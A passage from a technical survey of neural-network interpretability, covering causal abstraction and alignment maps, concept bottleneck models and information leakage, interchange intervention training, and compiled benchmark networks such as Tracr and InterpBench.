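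The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes. These algorithms can still differ in their intermediate steps, which researchers hope to discover by swapping activations.

### How the proof works

A small network receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. The algorithm being matched to it stores p and combines it with q later. But in one layer of the network, the first unit already holds the answer, and everything after that layer depends only on this unit. The network answers "yes" if the unit is above 0.5. The layer's second unit has a different value for each combination of p and q.

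| p, q | Activations | New coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | (0, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0.2) | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 0.3) | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0.4) | (4, 4) |

The alignment map renames the activations as shown in the last column. Each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input, so a researcher can read p from the first (1 or 2 means p is 0, and 3 or 4 means p is 1) and q from the second.

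Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 0. If the algorithm takes p from the source, both values are 1 and it answers "yes". In the new coordinates, the same swap turns (2, 2) into (3, 2). No input produces (3, 2), so whoever constructs the map can choose which activations it stands for, such as (0.9, 0.7), for which the network answers "yes". Swaps can create 12 new combinations. The map assigns three to unused activations that lead to "yes" and nine to unused activations that lead to "no". Every swap then has the predicted result, although the network uses p after this layer only through the answer.

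The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. If the inputs are countable, so are all the combinations that swaps create. But uncountably many activations lead to any given answer. If some activations lead to an answer without a tie, all sufficiently similar activations do too, and these fill a continuous region. The map can therefore always use new activations that lead to the right answer. The spare coordinate in each layer preserves the information that later variables need.

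The map in this proof contains the output the algorithm would give after each swap, and it supplies activations that make the network give the same output. A rotation could not do this in the example. The activations for the base and the source differ only in the second unit, by 0.1, so a swap along any single direction changes the first unit by at most 0.05, and the network still outputs "no".

The theorem can also apply to a ship detector that relies on water. If water is visible in all 500 ship photographs and in none of the others, the network solves the task on the whole set. If the network is also large enough, and no two photographs produce the same activations in any layer, some map will match it perfectly to an algorithm that stores whether there is a hull. The theorem stops applying once the team adds photographs of ships in dry dock, because the network gets those wrong.

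### Finding such maps in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained both rotations and more flexible maps made from reversible neural networks. They also tried using the units unchanged.

The first experiment used a puzzle in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. When the map was a rotation, scores for algorithms that store whether the objects in a pair match fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network, much as in earlier work. With a flexible map, the same algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the map. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

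An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored only about 50%, no better than guessing. The flexible map reached at most 55% even on its own 1.28 million training examples, but when trained on only 1,000 examples, it could fit more than 99% of them. It probably lacked the capacity to represent the very complicated function that the theorem requires.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained networks to use a particular algorithm. Let a, b and c say whether each of three pairs of objects matches. These two algorithms always give the same output:

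- (a and b) or (b and c)
- b and (a or c)

When the researchers trained a network to use the first formula, that algorithm scored almost perfectly in the relevant layer with rotations, and the other scored about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second formula, the first algorithm scored about 65%. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so no one could tell from the scores which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

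Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and outputs the other name. The models had 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible map, the researchers matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after full training, which had not learned the task either. Evidently a map can succeed even when the theorem's last assumption fails.

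The researchers repeated the test on the largest model at different stages of training. The model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout, but simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and rotations scored close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. Training thus seems to put the variable into a form that simple maps can reach, a change that testing only the most flexible map would miss.

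The sentences in these tests were new, but their names had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. On the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and a rotation still did reasonably well. So the success with random models probably depended on memorising something about particular names.

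### A stronger version of an old objection

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard compare the theorem to Putnam and Searle's argument that even a rock or a wall can count as running any program. Unlike Putnam's mapping, the theorem's maps also get the hypothetical cases right for every swap, and they give each variable its own coordinates. They therefore consider the theorem the stronger argument, and think it probably affects every causal account of implementation that philosophers have proposed. The theorem is weaker in another respect, because it requires a network that is large enough and already solves the task.

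Anderson and Piccinini's account may avoid the proof's conclusion, because it doesn't allow a physical state to carry more information than the value it maps to, and each coordinate in the proof identifies the entire input. But a strict reading of this rule would also exclude legitimate cases, such as the network that compares two numbers using units that hold the size of their difference.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed redescriptions, and are inclined to allow any class for a minimal notion of implementation, because a researcher with the right map can control the network perfectly and can change one variable without disturbing the others. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to understand more than a fixed list of a system's inputs and outputs,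 such as how it will handle untried inputs or what it will do after further training, and they often have only a vague idea of the task's boundaries.

Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. The child may be comparing the members of each pair and then comparing the two results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, what they stored about the faces did not represent sameness in general.

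Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe an odd circuit that solves the puzzle by storing D, whether the first pair matches, and E, the final answer, which it outputs. The answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does, so the second pair matches exactly when D and E are equal. A researcher can therefore redescribe D and E together as "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". Changing only the first of these means changing both D and E, and the output then matches that of the usual algorithm. On the minimal definition, the circuit implements that algorithm, though many people would hesitate to say that it solves the puzzle by comparing the two relations.

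### Which maps to allow

Restricting maps to rotations rules out the odd circuit, because the same change in D would have to raise E in some cases and lower it in others. Rotations also favoured the right algorithm in the networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use a known algorithm. And they suit how networks compute, because a unit starts by adding up weighted activations, so it can easily read a variable that lies along one direction.

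But networks don't have to store variables linearly. Csordás and colleagues found small networks that stored each symbol in a sequence as a vector, with its direction representing the symbol's identity and its size representing the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored non-linearly. This is weak evidence that there are none, because most of the research they cite looked only for linear ones. Rotations can also add to the scores themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

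Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network really uses, while those who allow any map can find whatever they look for. Preferring simpler maps could be a compromise, but researchers have no agreed way to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer in the map. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never resolved it. A preference for simplicity also wouldn't exclude the odd circuit, because its map can be written in one line.

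A better reason to prefer simple algorithms is that they let researchers count a network's mistakes as mistakes. Suppose a ship detector relies on hulls but misses flat barges. An algorithm that stores "there is a hull, and it isn't a barge's" matches the network better than one that stores "there is a hull". If researchers always chose the best match, they could never say that the network misrepresents a barge, because its mistake would be part of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a simpler, less accurate algorithm may still explain more, for example if it leads to better predictions or if a larger system treats the exceptions as errors to correct. The detector's designers can also prefer the simple algorithm because they wrote it down as what they wanted.

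Testing a map on new inputs seems the most useful restriction, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map fixed in advance will work on inputs that weren't used to build it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two limits might be given the price in Turkish lira.

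The result of such a test depends on which inputs are new. The random Pythia models were exposed by new names, but not by new sentences with familiar names. Some doubtful matches would survive any such test, because the odd circuit's map works for every input. Further training could still reveal a difference between networks. If a team retrained only the last layer to report whether the second pair matches, a network with a unit for that relation could learn the task easily, but a network with only D and E in that layer could not, because no weighted sum of D and E is high exactly when they are equal.

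### Several algorithms for one network

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one algorithm may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of a network) could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of a network's activation space.

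Some of these explanations may be compatible, as when one algorithm is a less detailed version of another. But an algorithm based on the intended concept and one based on a proxy could also both fit the same network. A team that tests only the algorithm it hopes to find would not learn that the other one fits too.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can check every network, they create variants of the two networks being compared by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then compare activations, treating two networks as similar if a linear function can turn one's activations into the other's. The score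 is close to 0 if a network is consistently more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and close to 1 if it is equally likely to be closer to either.

They first tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They devised six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the task with people's names, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.13 between them. Earlier research had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

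A design team could use this method to compare a trained network with one it had built to use the intended abstraction. But the result would depend on which alignments are allowed. Citing the theorem, Sun and Toneva note that if all alignments are allowed, any circuit for the task can count as an implementation of any interpretation. At the other extreme, if an interpretation is the full circuit and only one alignment is allowed, the two networks must have identical weights.

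### What a claim of implementation has to state

For a network that already gives the right answers, "the network implements the intended abstraction" may say little more than that. To have more content, the claim has to specify:

- the algorithm's variables and how they combine;
- the part of the network that holds them, the kind of map allowed and the data used to fit it;
- the inputs and swaps in the test, including cases in which the concept and its likely proxies come apart;
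- the score, along with the scores of rival algorithms and of a random network under the same procedure;
- what the match predicts about new inputs or further training.

Suppose a team wants a detector that reports only ships at sea, and its algorithm stores hull and water separately. The team might report that it fitted a rotation to one layer using photographs from ten harbours, then held the rotation fixed. In photographs from other harbours, including ships in dry dock and empty seas, 96% of swaps had the result the algorithm predicted. The same procedure scored 58% on an untrained copy of the network, and an algorithm with a single variable for "ship at sea" scored 70%. The team predicts that the rotation will also work for barges, which were not among the photographs, and a few dozen pictures of barges could prove this wrong. If the team had claimed only that some map exists, and the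 network met the theorem's assumptions, no swap could have been evidence against the claim.

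## Evidence from networks built around chosen concepts

A team that wants a network to represent hull and water as separate variables can choose the units for each before training and train the network accordingly, rather than search for the variables in a finished network. The units still need checking, because one labelled "hull" may also hold information about other things.

### Concept bottlenecks

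Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave one layer of a network exactly one unit for each concept. The earlier layers, g, turn a picture x into a predicted value for every concept, and the later layers, f, receive only those values:

answer = f(g(x))

This requires people to label the training pictures with the concepts as well as the answers. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten features of arthritis, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings. They compared three ways of training:

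- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn together, and training minimises the error in the answers plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the network get concepts wrong if this improves its answers.

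The x-ray figures are typical errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3:

| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by about two to seven percentage points. It also made the concepts easier to read from the network. Linear probes on the ordinary network misidentified about 9% of the bird attributes, while the bottleneck units misidentified about 3%.

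A person can also correct a bottleneck's concepts while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that unit to "no spur", and the later layers recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint network with λ = 0.01, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error, so that network's later layers must have relied on something other than the concepts.

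To test whether the networks used backgrounds as a proxy, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background. All the robins might appear against the sky, for example. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. The bottleneck benefited because many species have black wings, so pictures of black wings included many backgrounds, and no single background was a good proxy for them. The ship team would not get this benefit if every hull in its pictures were afloat, because water would predict "hull" as well as it predicts "ship".

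### What a concept score can carry

The units in a bottleneck usually hold scores between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no. Suppose a network sorts pictures of sparrows and finches, and one unit is supposed to indicate whether a wing is visible. Every picture shows a wing, but the unit's score is 0.51 for sparrows and 0.99 for finches.

Suppose a unit trained to detect wings scores every sparrow between 0.5 and 0.75 and every finch above 0.75. All these scores round to "wing present", so the unit is right every time. The presence of a wing can't distinguish the species, since both have wings, but the later layers can still classify every picture correctly by labelling any bird that scores above 0.75 a finch. If someone then confirms that a sparrow has a wing by setting its score to 1, the network's answer changes to "finch", even though the unit was already right.

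Researchers call this leakage. A bottleneck is supposed to work like an interface between two parts of a program, passing on whether there is a wing but not how the earlier layers detected it. Programmers hide such details so that they can replace one part without breaking the other. In the example, the later layers depend on a detail that the bottleneck should have hidden. If engineers replaced the earlier layers with others that detected wings equally well but scored 0.9 for both species, accuracy would fall to 50%.

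Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training x-ray networks with only one of the ten concepts. For one of these concepts, a predictor given the radiologists' true value had an error of 0.80. A joint bottleneck with a single unit for the same concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so that unit must have carried much more information than the concept. Independently trained networks did about as well as predictors given the true values.

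Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected the prediction of each bird attribute. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, even in independently trained networks, though the researchers warn that such maps may be unsuited to bottlenecks. One possible explanation is that the researchers, following Koh and colleagues, gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could recognise a species by its head and infer its wing pattern.

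Leakage can occur even with sequential training, in which the earlier layers learn the concepts before they could gain anything by encoding the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct label for both concepts was always no. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

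A score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between yes and no. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher score, though both scores mean "no". The scores therefore preserve some of the differences between other digits, even if nobody trained the network to preserve them.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. The true labels for those two numbers determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, both answers are equally likely, so the labels alone give an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, since that unit sometimes held information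 about the first two concepts instead.

### Yes-or-no concepts

The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, but this usually lowers accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) identifies two reasons for the drop and proposes a solution to each.

One reason is that bottlenecks normally predict each concept separately. Suppose an unclear picture shows an animal that has either fur or scales, each with a probability of 0.5. If the network decides on each separately, it will produce an animal with both a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts in sequence, so that once the network has settled on fur, it can rule out scales. These are their results for birds, in per cent:

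| Bottleneck | All attributes right | Species right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes or no, predicted separately | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The middle column is a strict measure, because a network that got each of 112 attributes wrong 3% of the time, independently, would get them all right for only about 3% of the pictures. But the same weakness appeared when the researchers supplied every true concept. Networks that used scores and were trained sequentially or jointly still misidentified birds, whereas the yes-or-no networks improved.

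The other reason is that the concepts may not contain enough information. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is the information the concepts c carry about the answer y, and I(y; c, x) is the information the concepts and the picture x carry about it together. With labels for only two of the three numbers in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, C is 0.5, because the labels determine the answer half the time and otherwise don't help predict it. To supply the missing information, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, which they can average out to get an answer based only on the named concepts.

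Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel might carry the named concepts too, in which case correcting a unit would have little effect. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also states that side channels sacrifice the ability to intervene. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, however, corrections worked about as well as in networks trained with all the concepts, except when the bird network had only one or two groups of concepts.

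Yes-or-no units don't guarantee a tight bottleneck, since ten of them can form 1,024 patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about handwritten digits. For concepts expressed as scores, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using d activations, it can very probably still do so using a number of random "concepts" proportional to d. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own short list of concepts.

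### Measuring leakage

Recent papers often measure leakage by comparing the information in a predicted concept ĉ with the information in the true concept c. The version in *CBM-Bench* (2026) is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the concept. In the example with sparrows and finches, the true concept carries no information about the species and the score carries 1 bit, which is all there is, so leakage is 1.

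But suppose the ship team's "hull" unit actually responds to water. On the original 1,000 photographs, water carries 0.71 bits about ships and a true hull label carries 1 bit. The difference is negative, so leakage is 0 even though the unit represents the wrong concept. The measure detects only extra information about the answer, so it doesn't detect a proxy that predicts the answer less well than the real concept.

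A low score can also mean that the network bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that resembles a control task for probes. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the network. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. Accuracy fell to about chance in networks with yes-or-no concepts, but a label-free bottleneck stayed nearly as accurate as before. This design avoids hand labelling by using concepts proposed by a language model and scores from a model that matches images to text.

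Leakage can involve a feature that isn't obviously related to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could therefore, in theory, encode the whole picture. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the unit towards 3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent. The sparrow and finch scores would then move towards the same number, so later layers would have less information for telling the birds apart. But the penalty compares units with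 concept labels, so it can't distinguish a concept from a proxy that matches its labels on every training picture.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should often allow leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A network that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets information about scales some other way. On this account, leakage is benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and still lets a person change each named concept.

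Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training step that replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalises the network if its answer is then wrong. In one experiment, a network with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones correctly identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with only the 22 concepts. The two networks' named units were almost equally accurate.

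The two networks also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five units with the most weight for each species. Two independently trained bottlenecks with different starting weights shared 4.5. A network that had unnamed units but skipped the extra training step shared only 2.0 with the independently trained bottleneck.

This is good evidence that leakage needn't prevent people from correcting a network, but it doesn't show what the 500 unnamed units encode. They might encode the shape of the tail or the background, and accuracy on ordinary photographs would not distinguish the two. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about such shortcuts are legitimate but treats them as a general problem of neural networks, separate from leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls leakage an instance of shortcut learning. Either can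 occur without the other, since a "wing" score can leak the shape of the beak, which is a valid clue to the species, and a "hull" unit can track water without any measured leakage. But a designer who wanted the network to ignore backgrounds would have to test the unnamed units before calling their leakage benign.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts extra information about the answer if designers control it, but considers it always undesirable for one concept's unit to carry information about another concept. Extra information is easier to manage in an unnamed channel that everyone knows about than hidden in a unit called "wing".

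An unnamed channel is hard to avoid in language models. A list of 112 attributes can largely determine a bird's species, but no list of that length could determine the next word of an arbitrary text. A bottleneck is more practical when the model only has to choose between a few answers. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same kind of leakage score to models that take in more than one kind of data, and studies how leakage varies with how well the models detect the concepts.

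### Training a network to follow an algorithm

A bottleneck specifies what some units should hold but leaves the later layers free to combine them in any way. Interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, specifies the combination too. Designers write an algorithm, assign each of its variables to a group of units, and swap the activations of those units between inputs during training. They then penalise the network when its output differs from what the algorithm would give after the same swap. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the total as

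L = L(task) + λ · L(swap)

The detector should report only ships at sea, so copying the hull units' activations from an image of a ship in dry dock into the network as it processes an image of empty sea should produce "yes". If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, a common penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, which is about 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.9.

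The swap also discourages some leakage. If the hull units held information about water too, the values swapped in from the dry dock would indicate that there was no water. If the later layers used that information, the network might answer "no" and incur a penalty that a plain bottleneck does not impose.

Designers can also use swaps to specify what a network should ignore. They choose two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a ship's paint, and penalise the network if swapping the hull units between them changes the answer.

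*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to diabetes, notes that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the swap loss reaches zero. This is a stronger result than a match found after training, because the designers chose the units in advance and can't fix a failed match by using a more complicated alignment map. But a loss of zero on the training pairs doesn't guarantee zero on others. If water appeared in all the team's ship photographs and no others, the labels for hull and water would be identical, and no swap could train the network to separate them.

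The method also requires designers to know which algorithm they want. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts it on this point with an approach in which the network must work out how its own parts function by intervening on them.

The target can also be another neural network. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model, GPT-2, to explain the decisions of classifiers that read text and images together, such as one that flags offensive memes. The language model receives the classifier's internal representation and produces an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers must then reach the same decision from the language model's output, even after the researchers swap activations in a random 20% of the units in both. In most tests, the explainer reproduced the classifier's decisions better when training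 included the swaps and a penalty for differences in weights than when it was trained only to copy those decisions.

The explanation here acts as a bottleneck, and it too can leak information. The copied layers receive the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole explanation, rather than the finished sentence. In the researchers' proof, these scores let the copied layers recover the classifier's representation exactly, which a short sentence could hardly do. The scores might therefore support the right decision even if the words a person reads leave out the real reason.

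### Networks with known internals

Researchers who look for a concept in an ordinary network usually can't check their result against the truth. *Tracr* (2023) makes this check possible with a compiler that translates programs in a readable language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, without any training. For example, a program that counts how often each letter occurs in "banana" stores 3 for each a, 2 for each n and 1 for the b. Researchers know which part of the compiled transformer holds these counts, so they can see whether a probe or an alignment search finds it.

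If a program uses six parts of a network and a method reports eight, five of them correctly, it has found five sixths of the true parts, and three eighths of the parts it reported are wrong. Testing a method properly takes many programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 in *TracrBench*, along with their compiled weights. They hoped a language model could write most of the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people had to write the others.

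Tests with known answers can expose serious failures. In such tests, most of the sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tried on artificial activations failed, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could not distinguish between two formulas.

A method that works on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled networks have limited realism and expects that nobody will ever compile a full language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings about compiled transformers may not generalise to naturally trained ones. One likely reason is that a compiled network contains only what somebody wrote into it. A program that detects ship hulls has no variable for water, so a method can't confuse the two. Researchers could make the test harder by writing a program that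 calculates both but uses only one to produce its output. A good method should then find both variables and show that only one affects the output.

Researchers can also use interchange intervention training to make a network follow a known program. Its weights come from gradient descent, like those of ordinary networks, but its designers know which units should hold which variables. *InterpBench*, a collection of such semi-synthetic transformers, uses a stricter version of the training that also stops parts of the network outside the intended program from affecting the output. Without that restriction, a network could pass the swap tests and still compute some of its answers in those parts, and a method that correctly reported this would appear wrong.
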